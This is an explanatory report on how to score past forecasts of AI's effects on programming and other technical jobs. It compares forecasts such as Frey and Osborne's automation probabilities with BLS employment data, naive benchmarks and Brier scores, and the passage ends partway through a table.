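# Past predictions about AI's effects on technical jobs, scored against what happened

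## How a job forecast can be scored

A job forecast is a statement about how many people will do some kind of work at a later date, or how they will do it. Governments have published job forecasts for decades. Since about 2011, consultancies, think tanks, economists and AI companies have added many about technical work, meaning the work of programmers, software developers and researchers. Some forecasters expected shortages of these workers, while others expected machines to replace a large share of them. People use these forecasts to make plans. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the country's official job counts and ten-year projections for hundreds of occupations. According to its *Employment Projections* release of August 2026, users of those projections include students, career counsellors and state agencies that decide which training to pay for.

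Many of the forecasts' target dates have passed, so anyone can compare those forecasts with what happened. The comparison takes some care, and many forecasts can't be scored because no outcome could have proved them wrong.

### Checkable forecasts

A checkable forecast names a quantity or event, a population and a date. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments, described how well-known pundits make dramatic statements without giving a time frame or likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review of old predictions by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, includes forecasts that can and can't be checked. A 1980 forecast put the world's population at 6.35 billion in 2000, which anyone can check. A 1964 forecast predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988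 but didn't specify how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable.

The claim that "AI will transform programming" is too vague to score, because it could be about jobs, pay or working habits, in any country, at any time. One checkable version is that US employers will have at least 10 percent fewer software developer jobs in May 2030 than in May 2025, according to the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), the yearly BLS survey of employers. Another is that at least half of US professional developers will use an AI tool every working day by the end of 2027, according to a survey that the forecaster names in advance. Both are fair readings of the original claim, so if only one came true, whoever made the claim could still say they were right.

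A forecast should name its data source because sources can give different results. OEWS leaves out the self-employed, whereas the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly survey of households, includes them. If thousands of developers left their employers to work for themselves, the OEWS count would fall but the CPS count would not. *What will the percent change in people employed as software developers*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, lists a rise in self-employment as one reason to expect a lower count. OEWS figures also pool three years of surveys, so a sudden drop shows up late.

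A forecast's score can also depend on how occupations are defined. "Computer programmer" and "software developer" are separate official occupations in the US. Programmers mainly write and test code to a specification, while developers also design software, so a forecast about "programmers" can be right for one occupation and wrong for the other. Statisticians also revise the categories periodically, as they did in 2010 and 2018. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which collects forecasts for many US occupations, scores them by the 2025 definitions even if the categories change.

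### Forecasts, projections and exposure scores

A percentage beside an occupation's name can mean three quite different things. A forecast is a claim about what will happen.

A projection is a claim about what would happen if certain assumptions held. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calls its numbers "a projection and not a forecast". They assume full employment in the target year, no pandemic, no major new war, and technology that advances at its past pace. Assuming full employment means the number of jobs follows the number of people who want to work, so no projection made this way can show a lasting shortage of work across the whole economy, whatever AI does. The Bureau also says its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than in the past.

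A fair way to test a projection is to compare the number with the outcome, then check which assumptions held. Skipping the comparison would be too generous to the publisher, because students and training agencies use the number as a forecast, whatever the publisher calls it.

Forecasters can also attach conditions on purpose. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), economists, AI company staff and other groups gave one set of forecasts without conditions and another that assumed "rapid" AI progress. If progress is not rapid, nobody can score the second set.

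An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work a technology could do or speed up. It gives no date or number of jobs, so it cannot turn out wrong the way a forecast can. Employment also depends on demand. Suppose a tool doubles each developer's output and makes software cheaper. With the same exposure score, employers would need 25% fewer developers if customers then wanted 1.5 times as much software, and 50% more if they wanted three times as much.

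Teachers rank high on exposure, yet Metaculus forecasters expect only a mild decline in their jobs, because parents and schools want a person in the classroom. Exposure scores also vary with the AI model that does the rating. According to IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, the share of occupations with "high direct exposure" ran from 14 to 51 percent across models. Higher exposure went with job losses under one model's ratings and with job gains under another's.

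### Direction, size and the naive benchmark

Suppose an occupation had 90,000 jobs in 2015 and 100,000 in 2020. In 2020 someone forecast 120,000 for 2025, but the actual count was 108,000.

The crudest test of a forecast is whether it got the direction of change right. This test is easy to pass when most occupations grow. For 2014 to 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports that the agency got the direction right 86 percent of the time. But only 4 of the 22 major occupational groups shrank in those years, so a forecaster who predicted growth for every group would have been right about 18 of them, or 82 percent.

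The size of the error says more. The forecast was for growth of 20 percent and actual growth was 8 percent, so the error is 12 percentage points. Whether 12 points is bad depends on how hard the occupation was to predict, and for that the forecast needs a rival. A naive benchmark is a forecast that takes almost no effort, such as "no change" or "the past trend continues". The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Methods of Projections Evaluation* also uses a third kind, in which each occupation keeps its share of all jobs. If total employment grew by 4 percent between 2020 and 2025, the invented example comes out like this:

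| Method | Jobs in 2025 | Change from 2020 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast | 120,000 | +20% | 12 points too high |
| No change | 100,000 | 0% | 8 points too low |
| Past trend continues | 110,000 | +10% | 2 points too high |
| Same share of all jobs | 104,000 | +4% | 4 points too low |
| Actual count | 108,000 | +8% | |

The forecaster got the direction right and still lost to all three naive methods. Professional forecasts can also fail to beat simple methods. Stekler and Thomas (2005), in *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000*, found that projections from 1989 were in most cases about as accurate as simple extrapolation. However, a critic with several benchmarks can always pick the one that happened to do best, so critics should choose the benchmark before they know the result.

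### The Brier score

Some forecasters give probabilities. If someone gives an event a 70 percent chance and it fails to happen, the forecast was not necessarily bad, since such events should fail three times in ten. Probabilities need scoring in batches, and the usual tool is the Brier score. Code each outcome *o* as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the gap between the probability *p* and the outcome, square it, and average over all *N* forecasts:

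Brier score = (1/N) × [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (p_N − o_N)²]

Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and lower is better. Here are three invented forecasts about one occupation:

| Event | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs grow | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Pay falls | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 |
| The largest employer closes | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.54, so the average across the three forecasts is 0.18. Answering 50 percent every time would score 0.25. Rounding these forecasts to certainties (1, 0 and 0) would score 0.33, which is worse than either.

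Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome encourages forecasters to report what they believe, as Kolassa explains in *The Brier score and its decomposition*. Suppose you believe an event has a 70 percent chance. If you say so, your expected score is 0.21. If you say 100 percent, it is 0.30, which is worse. Without squaring, the expected scores would be 0.42 and 0.30, so you would do better by exaggerating.

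Older papers use a different scale. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) added up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so its scores run from 0 to 2. Its ten sample rain forecasts scored 0.19, which is 0.095 on the modern scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting 30 percent every time, which is the naive benchmark for probabilities, would have scored 0.42, or 0.21 on the modern scale.

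In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) gave machine-learning researchers' predictions about 32 narrow tasks a score of 0.19 on the modern scale. If the researchers had placed every task one and a half times further off, or one and a half times nearer, their predictions would have scored 0.26 or 0.27. Levermore had to decide whether AI had reached each milestone, and calls some of those decisions subjective. Scoring against job counts avoids that problem, but few job forecasts include probabilities.

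### The problem of attribution

A count of developer jobs is enough to check a forecast that they will fall by 10 percent. Checking whether AI caused the fall also requires knowing how many jobs there would have been without AI, which nobody can observe.

Several changes that could affect technical jobs overlapped around 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had begun raising interest rates in March and had raised them by more than 5 percentage points in all by the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and people moved their spending away from online services as the economy reopened.

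A tax rule changed in the same year. For decades, American companies could deduct research and development costs, which usually include developers' salaries, in the year they spent the money. From 2022 they had to spread the deduction over several years, with only 10 percent of domestic costs deductible in the first. In *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D*, Cowx, Lester and Nessa (2025) compared companies whose accounting year ended in December 2022, which the rule already covered, with companies whose year had ended up to three months earlier. They estimate that the most research-intensive companies cut R&D spending by $18.0 billion in the first year. Even so, *Section 174 is reversed*, an article in The Pragmatic Engineer newsletter on the rule's later repeal, says the rule may have contributed to weak hiring of software engineers but was probably not the main cause.

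Economists disagree about how much of the downturn these events explain. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, blame interest rates. Both work for Google, which sells AI, but their evidence on timing is strong. Job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that the exposed occupations are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than others. But they acknowledge that, after controlling for firm-wide changes, the relative fall in young workers' employment becomes notable only in 2024. AI is therefore a poor explanation for the first year of the slump, but a more plausible one for what came later.

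One way to build a counterfactual is to assume that every industry kept its mix of occupations. Suppose 60 percent of coders work in software firms and 40 percent in banks. If software firms grow by 5 percent and banks not at all, coder jobs should grow by 3 percent. If coder jobs grow by only 1 percent, something specific to coders has reduced their growth by 2 percentage points. Crane and Soto (2026) made this comparison with US data in *AI and Coder Employment* and found that, since ChatGPT's release, coder jobs had grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than growth in their industries would imply.

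The two Federal Reserve economists warn against reading the figure as a simple effect of AI, because a tax rule that makes developers more expensive would affect it in the same way. Using a statistical test, they also find a break in the series in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, though they suspect that the end of the pandemic distorted the result.

Job counts are therefore much more reliable than estimates of what caused them to change. When a forecast attributes a change in jobs to AI, its number can be scored like any other, but the attribution has to be judged using estimates like these.

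### The problem of selection

People arguing over whether long-range forecasting works tend to list either predictions that look prescient or embarrassing failures, depending on their side. Open Philanthropy found that most arguments on the subject take this form. Neither kind of list is strong evidence about forecasting in general. If 64 people answer six yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, on average one of them will get all six right, and that person will get attention for what was only luck.

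Some forecasts are too vague to score, and even precise ones can become impossible to score when the data used to check them change. Because of the pandemic, the Bureau of Labor Statistics did not evaluate its 2010–2020 projections. Its evaluation for 2012–2022 covered only occupations whose official codes matched one to one in both years, so it left out any occupation that statisticians had split or merged in between.

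### The grades and the cases

Each forecast in the sections that follow gets one of five grades, on the evidence available in December 2026:

- Met: the outcome fell where the forecast put it.
- Partly met: a substantial part of the claim held, for instance the direction but not the size.
- Missed: the outcome fell clearly elsewhere.
- Still open: the date has not arrived, or the figures for it are not out.
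- Not scorable: the wording is too vague, or no data exist.

A forecast can come true and still be less accurate than a naive benchmark, so the benchmark appears beside the grade where there is enough data to calculate it. Projections are graded on their published numbers, with a note of any assumption that failed.

This report covers forecasts published since about 2011 that concern programmers, researchers or the movement of skilled people and are detailed enough to test. It also includes a few well-known forecasts that are too vague to meet that standard, because so many people repeated them. The selection was made by hand and favours famous forecasts, so the share graded "met" does not estimate how often job forecasts come true. This bias affects the BLS projections least, because the agency publishes a figure for every occupation on a regular schedule, which keeps unremarkable correct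 forecasts on record along with the misses.

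## What has happened to programmers and software developers

American employers had 1,687,890 software developers and 92,230 computer programmers in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). From May 2024 to May 2025, developer jobs grew by 2.0 percent from 1,654,440, programmer jobs fell by 16 percent from 109,870, and all jobs grew by 0.8 percent. The 2025 figures, released on 15 May 2026, were still the survey's latest in December 2026.

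Most forecasts about these jobs look five or ten years ahead, so scoring them requires a longer data series. The Bureau changed its definitions and method partway through that series, so careless comparisons of figures from before and after the changes can make growth look like decline.

### Computer programmers

| May | Programmer jobs | Average yearly change since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 316,790 | |
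| 2013 | 312,340 | −1.4% |
| 2014 | 302,150 | −3.3% |
| 2016 | 271,200 | −5.3% |
| 2019 | 199,540 | −9.7% |
| 2024 | 109,870 | −11.2% |
| 2025 | 92,230 | −16.1% |

The first three counts come from Bureau of Labor Statistics releases for 2012, 2013 and 2014. The New Mexico Department of Workforce Solutions reprints the national figure for 2016, and the 2019 count is in the bureau's *May 2019 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*.

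Programmer jobs fell faster in each interval than in the one before, and this acceleration began long before ChatGPT. Just over half of the jobs lost between 2012 and 2025 were already gone by May 2019.

If the 2016–2019 rate of decline had continued, there would have been about 108,000 programmer jobs in 2025. The actual count was 15 percent lower. The old trend accounts for about 85 percent of the jobs lost after 2019. Anyone who attributes more than the remaining share to AI has to argue that the decline would otherwise have slowed.

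Part of the fall may come from jobs being reclassified. Design work officially belongs to developers, so a programmer who is given some of it can be counted as a developer without anyone being hired or fired. Programmers' average pay rose by 14 percent between 2019 and 2025, compared with 30 percent for all workers. Weak demand for programmers would produce that gap, but so would employers giving their best-paid programmers a developer's title.

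### Software developers and the 2018 codes

Until 2018, the official classification listed applications developers and systems software developers as two occupations. The 2018 revision merged them into one and made software testers a separate occupation.

The change reached the published figures slowly because each OEWS estimate combines six half-yearly survey panels. According to the Job Center of Wisconsin, a state employment service, the Bureau of Labor Statistics began using the new codes with the November 2018 panel, so the May 2019 estimate combined four panels under the old codes with two under the new. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2021) calls this mixture a "hybrid" structure, and the 2019 table lists developers and testers on one line.

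Software developers first appeared as a single occupation in the figures for May 2021. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and wages for newly defined occupations, May 2021* (2022) reports nearly 1.4 million of them, and HRMorning's *BLS changes occupation definitions* gives the exact numbers, 1,364,180 developers and 190,120 testers. The Bureau also changed its estimation method in the same release, which created a second break in the data. For employers that gave no usable answers, the new method estimates staffing from similar employers that did answer.

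| May | Developers | Developers and testers together |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 (old codes) | 978,040 | |
| 2013 (old codes) | 1,017,340 | |
| 2014 (old codes) | 1,068,870 | |
| 2019 (hybrid) | | 1,406,870 |
| 2021 | 1,364,180 | 1,554,300 |
| 2022 | 1,534,790 | 1,731,210 |
| 2024 | 1,654,440 | 1,854,240 |
| 2025 | 1,687,890 | 1,874,630 |

The figures under the old occupation codes are the sum of applications and systems developers. For 2022, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published the developer count on its page for the occupation and the tester count in a separate list.

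Like for like, the number rose by 10 percent from 2019 to 2021. Comparing the 2019 figure with the 2021 figure for developers alone would show a fall of 3 percent.

Comparing 2012 with 2025 requires an assumption about how the old codes classified testers. The hybrid line suggests that the Bureau had counted at least some of them as developers. If it had counted none, developer jobs grew by 73 percent over the 13 years, and if it had counted all of them, the comparable figure is 92 percent. A forecast from before 2018 that gives a number for "software developers" should therefore be scored against both figures, and a grade that depends on which one is used is weak.

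Relabelling programmers as developers doesn't change the combined number of the two. That number grew by 37 percent from 2012 to 2025, or by 52 percent if testers are included. So even if every lost programmer job was only given a new title, employers were adding people who write software.

Before the pandemic, applications developers accounted for most of the growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 586,340 of them in 2012, 849,230 in 2017 and 903,160 in 2018, an increase of about 7.5 percent a year. The number of systems developers was roughly flat in the early part of the period.

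The combined number of developers and testers grew by 11 percent between May 2021 and May 2022, but growth then slowed to about 3.5 percent a year until 2024 and to 1.1 percent in the latest year.

### Why the survey shows turning points late

The May 2025 estimate combines panels from November 2022, May and November 2023, May and November 2024, and May 2025. Together they cover about 1.1 million workplaces, far more than one panel could, so the Bureau can publish figures for small occupations and small places. The drawback is that old answers stay in the estimate for three years, so the May 2025 figure still includes answers from November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

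The Bureau's estimates can make a sudden drop in the share of developers look gradual. Suppose developers make up 20 percent of the staff at a group of firms, and just after one May the firms all cut the share to 16 percent. If every panel counts equally, the next May's estimate is 18.7 percent, because four of its six panels were taken before the cut. The estimate falls to 17.3 percent a year later and reaches 16 percent only in the third year. The Bureau's model doesn't weight panels exactly equally, so the real delay may differ somewhat.

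The delay affects the mix of occupations inside firms much more than the size of the firms, because the Bureau scales its estimates to recent employment records from the unemployment insurance system. The developer count falls fairly promptly if software companies shrink, but responds slowly if they stay the same size and need fewer developers for each project. Replacement by AI would look like the second case, so OEWS is slowest to reflect the change that many of the forecasts predicted.

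Pooling also complicates comparisons between neighbouring years. The May 2024 and May 2025 estimates share four of their six panels. Apart from changes in industry size, they differ because the later estimate replaces the panels of November 2021 and May 2022 with those of November 2024 and May 2025, so the "yearly" change is about a third of a three-year change. Developers' share of all jobs rose slightly, from 10.7 to 10.9 per thousand, so their share was probably at least as high in the newest panels as in those from the hiring boom. But if the share climbed until 2023 and then fell back, this comparison would miss both movements.

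Iscenko and Curto Millet dated the peak in advertisements for the most AI-exposed occupations to spring 2022. The OEWS count of developers rose by another 7.8 percent over the next two years. Both can be accurate because job advertisements start falling much sooner than headcounts, since an employer can stop advertising long before its staff shrinks.

Sampling error is a smaller worry. The Bureau put the relative standard error of its developer count at 0.4 percent in May 2022. If the error was similar in 2024 and 2025, the latest rise of 2 percent is larger than sampling error would normally produce. The federal shutdown in autumn 2025 delayed the May 2025 panel, but the panel's response rate was in the normal range.

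### The latest year, occupation by occupation

Developers are one of five occupations in the official group for people who build software and websites. The group as a whole stopped growing between May 2024 and May 2025.

| Occupation | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,654,440 | 1,687,890 | +2.0% |
| Software testers | 199,800 | 186,740 | −6.5% |
| Web and digital interface designers | 111,400 | 113,330 | +1.7% |
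| Computer programmers | 109,870 | 92,230 | −16.1% |
| Web developers | 78,860 | 70,190 | −11.0% |
| Whole group | 2,154,370 | 2,150,380 | −0.2% |

The group had grown by about 4 percent a year from 2019 to 2024, so this is a real slowdown, and pooling the panels probably understates it. The job losses were among programmers, testers and web developers. The number of data scientists rose by 12 percent, and the total for all computer and mathematical jobs rose by 1.3 percent.

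The whole group is the fairest test of a forecast about "coding jobs" that doesn't name an occupation.

The choice of starting year also matters. *The data does not show mass unemployment* (Lemire, 2026) points out that the United States had more software developers relative to its population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay was slightly higher. The counts rule out a collapse, but more than half of the rise came in the first year, before ChatGPT was released. The counts also leave out people who are looking for work.

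### A pattern older than generative AI

Occupations that resemble programming were growing slowly for years before generative AI. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, studied this in *Execution and Evaluation* using O*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation does. Gan had a language model score all 19,265 task descriptions in it by how much the worker produces something, such as code or a report, or judges whether work is right. Gan calls producing something execution, and by this measure programmers do a lot of it. Four people who scored a sample of 200 tasks disagreed a good deal, but the model's scores matched their average better than any one person's scores matched the other three's.

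Gan then matched the old codes to the new and compared the scores with OEWS job counts for 323 white-collar occupations. In every period, occupations that scored ten points higher on execution, on a scale of 100, grew more slowly, by about 0.9 percent a year in 2012–2016, 1.4 percent in 2016–2019, 1.0 percent in 2019–2022 and 1.4 percent in 2022–2025. The trend shows no visible break after 2022.

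The test could have missed a moderate AI effect, though, because with this many occupations it could reliably detect only a change of about 0.9 points a year or more, nearly as large as the gap itself. The pattern also comes mostly from differences between broad families of work, such as office support and management. Within a family, it shrinks to about a fifth of its size and is no longer statistically significant, so it does little to explain why programmers and developers, who belong to the same family, moved in opposite directions.

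Results based on exposure scores differ slightly. Gan used scores from early 2023, when GPT-4 was new. More exposed occupations were already growing more slowly than less exposed ones in 2016–2019. The gap narrowed during the pandemic years, then widened after 2022 to more than twice its pandemic size. The widening is statistically clear compared with 2019–2022 but not with 2016–2019, and some of it may be a return to the pre-pandemic pattern.

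Gan comes closest to showing an AI effect in a comparison that uses Anthropic's records of what people ask its Claude models to do. Between 2022 and 2025, employment fell by an average of 4.6 percent in occupations above the middle on both execution and AI use, and grew by 6.9 percent in occupations below the middle on both. About half of that gap remains when Gan compares occupations within the same family and allows for how routine the work is. But the usage records begin in December 2024, near the end of the period, so they can't show that AI use came before the changes in employment.

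If AI adoption were driving the pattern, execution-heavy jobs should have shrunk most in sectors that adopted AI early. Gan found some sign of this for 2022–2025. But the estimate for 2016–2019 was about as large, though much less certain. The effect also changed sign once Gan controlled for how much other software each sector used.

Interest rates do not explain the pattern either. Gan added a measure of how much each occupation depends on rate-sensitive industries and found that it made no significant difference to job growth between 2019 and 2025. This weakens the interest-rate explanation for white-collar occupations in general, but it does not settle the case of technology companies that hired too many people in 2021.

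### Young workers

The strongest evidence for an AI effect concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2025) used payroll records that include employees' ages and occupations. It found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 20 percent from its peak in late 2022. Gan reports that the study estimated a relative decline of 16 percent for workers of that age across all AI-exposed occupations. A relative decline is measured against a comparison group, so part of it can come from growth in that group.

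Two details favour an AI explanation. The adjustment was in the number of jobs and hardly at all in pay, and it was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them with it. A general slump in technology hiring would not obviously be concentrated in the same occupations, but it could be by coincidence if the occupations that people automate most, such as programming, had also hired most heavily in 2021.

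The fall among young developers is compatible with the growth in the total. If 8 percent of developers are aged 22 to 25, that is about 135,000 people, and a 20 percent fall over nearly three years would be a loss of 27,000. The OEWS count of all developers rose by 33,450 in the latest year alone. OEWS doesn't record age, so it can't be used to score forecasts about entry-level jobs.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), whose results Gan summarises, used résumé data on about 65 million American workers to compare firms that adopted generative AI with firms that didn't. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate the technology into its business. Within six quarters of early 2023, junior employment at adopters had fallen by about 9 percent relative to other firms, while senior employment showed no break. The adopters had slowed their hiring of juniors rather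 than dismissing more of them. Comparing firms in this way is closer to a test of AI itself than comparing occupations, but firms chose whether to adopt, and the adopters may have been about to hire fewer juniors anyway.

Remote work is a rival explanation. Jobs that AI can do tend to be jobs that people can do from home, and employers may prefer not to train beginners remotely. When Gan, Lambert and Schindler (2026) put both factors into the same analysis of hiring, the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero, while the remote-work effect remained. Gan's own comparisons for the years after 2022 don't control for remote work, so they are open to the same objection.

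Gan used household survey data (CPS) for 2019 to 2025 to compare people aged 22 to 30 with people aged 35 to 64, and found no sign that younger workers in execution-heavy or AI-exposed occupations had become less likely to have a job. The test was precise enough to rule out an effect much larger than 0.8 percentage points. But it covers only people who are working or looking for work, and it doesn't identify those who wanted to be developers but took other jobs, such as working in a shop. If firms have mainly stopped hiring beginners, Gan's test would miss most of the damage, which could explain why its result differs from the payroll study's.

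Evidence from China also suggests that AI has affected hiring. Yu and colleagues (2026), again as summarized by Gan, matched job advertisements, applications and employers' replies on the recruitment site Zhaopin. After ChatGPT's release, the more exposed occupations drew more applications, applicants to them received fewer positive replies, and employers asked for more skills in their advertisements.

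A freeze on hiring junior developers would take a long time to show up in the total number of developers. In Gan's model, senior workers come from the juniors hired some years earlier, so their number holds steady until the first small cohort is old enough to be senior, then falls slowly. If 3.3 percent of senior workers leave each year, half of the eventual fall arrives about 21 years after that cohort reaches seniority. No data can test this yet, but the model implies that the total could look healthy in 2025 or 2030 even if the forecasts of trouble for beginners were right.

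## Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities and later exposure scores

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, both at Oxford, estimated that 47 percent of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation. They published a probability for each of 702 occupations, including computer programmers and software developers, and the resulting ranking can be tested against job counts. Other researchers applied the probabilities to dozens of other countries, including Germany, Japan and South Africa. Many people repeated the 47 percent figure as a forecast that about half of all jobs would disappear within twenty years, which is not quite what Frey and Osborne wrote.

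### How they got 47 percent

Frey and Osborne began with the O*NET database, which had usable ratings for 702 occupations. Those occupations accounted for 138 million jobs in 2010, about 97 percent of the total.

They then worked with machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as 1 (automatable) or 0 (not automatable), based on each occupation's description and tasks. They chose the occupations whose labels they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 only if they believed the best equipment of the day could do every task in it, given enough data. *Behind the headline number*, a 2019 critique by the economists Coelli and Borland, lists 37 occupations labelled 1, including cashiers, accountants and technical writers, and 33 labelled 0, including lawyers, physicists and civil engineers.

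Frey and Osborne next looked for traits that separated the two groups. They expected three kinds of work to be hard to automate: handling objects in untidy surroundings, thinking creatively and dealing with people. They used nine O*NET ratings to represent these. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped work spaces represented handling objects, while originality and fine arts represented creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others represented dealing with people.

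They then trained a classifier, a program that learns to predict labels, on the nine ratings. It estimates a hidden number *f* for each occupation and converts it into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

The probability is 50 percent when *f* is 0, 88 percent when *f* is 2, and 5 percent when *f* is −3. The estimate of *f* for a new occupation depends mostly on the labels of occupations with similar ratings. If no labelled occupation is similar, *f* stays near 0 and the probability near 50 percent.

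Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the 70 occupations and predicting the labels of the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the automatable one higher 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. So the labels followed a consistent pattern, but the test can't show that they were right, because it compared the predictions only with other labels by the same people.

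Finally, Frey and Osborne ran the classifier on all 702 occupations, including the 70 they had labelled. Some results contradicted the labels. The experts had given waiters a 0 (not automatable), but the classifier gave them a 94 percent probability of automation. It gave surveyors, labelled 1 (automatable), a probability of 38 percent. They saw this as an advantage, since the classifier could correct mistaken labels.

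Frey and Osborne classed an occupation as high risk if its probability of automation was 70 percent or more. These occupations employed 47 percent of workers, or about 65 million people. Another 19 percent worked in medium-risk occupations and 33 percent in low-risk ones, where the probability was below 30 percent.

### What they said about dates

Frey and Osborne wrote that high-risk occupations were automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They said they were not trying to estimate how many jobs machines would actually take, because that would depend on wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public acceptance.

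Elsewhere in the paper, Frey and Osborne suggested treating the probabilities as "a rough timeline", with high-risk occupations automated relatively soon. They described a first wave in which machines would probably replace most transport, logistics and office support workers, followed by a plateau. Readers could reasonably take this for a forecast.

### Programmers and developers

Frey and Osborne put the probability of automation at 48 percent for computer programmers, 13 percent for systems software developers and 4.2 percent for applications developers. None of the three was among the 70 labelled occupations, so the figures came from the classifier alone.

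Frey and Osborne's probabilities ranked programmers, systems developers and applications developers in the right order, so the ranking is **met**. Programmer jobs fell by 70 percent between May 2013 and May 2025, while developer jobs grew by at least 66 percent. Applications developers also grew faster than systems developers until statisticians merged the two in 2018. Chance would produce the right order one time in six.

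Frey and Osborne deserve only modest credit for ranking programmers as more at risk than developers. Programmer jobs were already shrinking in 2013 and developer jobs already growing, so anyone who extended those trends would have produced the same ranking. The 48 percent probability for programmers is also close to the classifier's default of 50 percent, so the classifier may have learned little about programmers from the labelled occupations. Frey and Osborne also expected progress in medium-risk occupations to depend mainly on machines' perception and dexterity, which have nothing to do with writing code.

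Frey and Osborne foresaw programs that write code to a human's specification. They wrote that such programs were "likely to eventually improve upon human programmers", just as automatically optimised compilers had overtaken hand-written ones, but they gave no date. In February 2026 Spotify announced that its best developers had not written any code since December. But more than half of the lost programmer jobs had disappeared by 2019, before any such tool was in wide use, so for most of the period the ranking held without the technology that was supposed to justify it.

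### What drives the result

Coelli and Borland rebuilt Frey and Osborne's estimate with simpler statistical models and compared the share of workers at high risk under different cut-offs. Their counts leave out the self-employed, so they put 48 percent of workers at high risk, compared with Frey and Osborne's 47 percent.

| Cut-off for "high risk" | Frey and Osborne's classifier | Simple model |
|---|---|---|
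| 50% | 64% | 58% |
| 60% | 60% | 56% |
| 70% | 48% | 54% |
| 80% | 43% | 49% |
| 90% | 31% | 38% |
| 95% | 17% | 31% |

The 70 percent threshold is arbitrary, and moving it changes the headline figure a lot. Changing the model while keeping that threshold matters less, and a third model gave 55 percent. Coelli and Borland concluded that the problem lay in the hand-labelling. The experts labelled 53 percent of their sample as automatable, and a model that reproduces those labels will tend to class about half of all occupations the same way. But the sample was not random. It consisted of the 70 occupations the experts felt surest about, so the share they labelled automatable is weak evidence about the whole economy.

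Some of the labels also look odd. The experts marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although O*NET's task list for those jobs includes interviewing workers and advising managers. Coelli and Borland thought the experts had too little information about the jobs. They also pointed out that collecting data is a large part of many skilled jobs, and that assuming enough data were available ignored this work.

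Across all the occupations, those that need manual dexterity had higher automation probabilities. This contradicts part of the theory, because their probabilities should be low if machines struggle with awkward physical work.

Another problem is that Frey and Osborne counted everyone in an occupation together, though people with the same job title do different things. In an OECD working paper, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) used a survey of what individual workers do, and in a 2017 follow-up they put only 9 percent of US jobs at risk. That figure is probably too low, because the survey data distinguish only 39 broad groups of occupations. Coelli and Borland think this accounts for most of the difference from Frey and Osborne's 47 percent.

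### Checks against job counts

Coelli and Borland also tested the probabilities against US employment from 2013 to 2018, asking only whether occupations with higher probabilities grew more slowly. They didn't expect high-risk jobs to vanish, since Frey and Osborne had not claimed they would.

Occupations that Frey and Osborne rated high-risk grew by about 7.4 percent, slightly less than the 10.9 percent for the rest, and chance could explain the gap. When the full probabilities were used instead of a cut-off, the link between automation risk and slower growth was statistically significant, but it explained only about 2 percent of the variation in growth.

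The link between automation probabilities and job growth mostly disappeared when Coelli and Borland added an older way of sorting jobs, by whether the work is routine and whether it is manual or mental. Routine office and sales jobs had grown by about 1 percent and the other groups by 11 or 12 percent, and the probabilities added nothing reliable beyond that. The worst single error was for personal care aides, who had an automation probability of 74 percent but nearly doubled in number in five years.

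Handel reached a similar conclusion in a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. He traced employment from 1999 in the occupations that writers on automation most often named as examples, and found little sign that job losses had sped up or that past trends had broken. He also showed that counts of jobs at risk can easily be too high. Some estimates treated three million drivers as vulnerable to self-driving trucks, but only 1.7 million of them drove heavy trucks, and many of those did not work the long motorway routes that suit the technology best.

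*Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment* (Handel, 2026) compared the predictions of mass job loss with employment data for 2010 to 2023. The data strongly supported the official projections of gradual change and showed little evidence of mass displacement. They end only a year after ChatGPT's release, so they test the forecasts of the 2010s much better than they test the effects of language models.

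In a newer check from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) matched Frey and Osborne's probabilities to job counts for 70 occupations and averaged the changes in employment from 2019 to 2024.

| Frey and Osborne's risk group | Occupations | Average change in jobs, 2019–2024 | Share of occupations that shrank |
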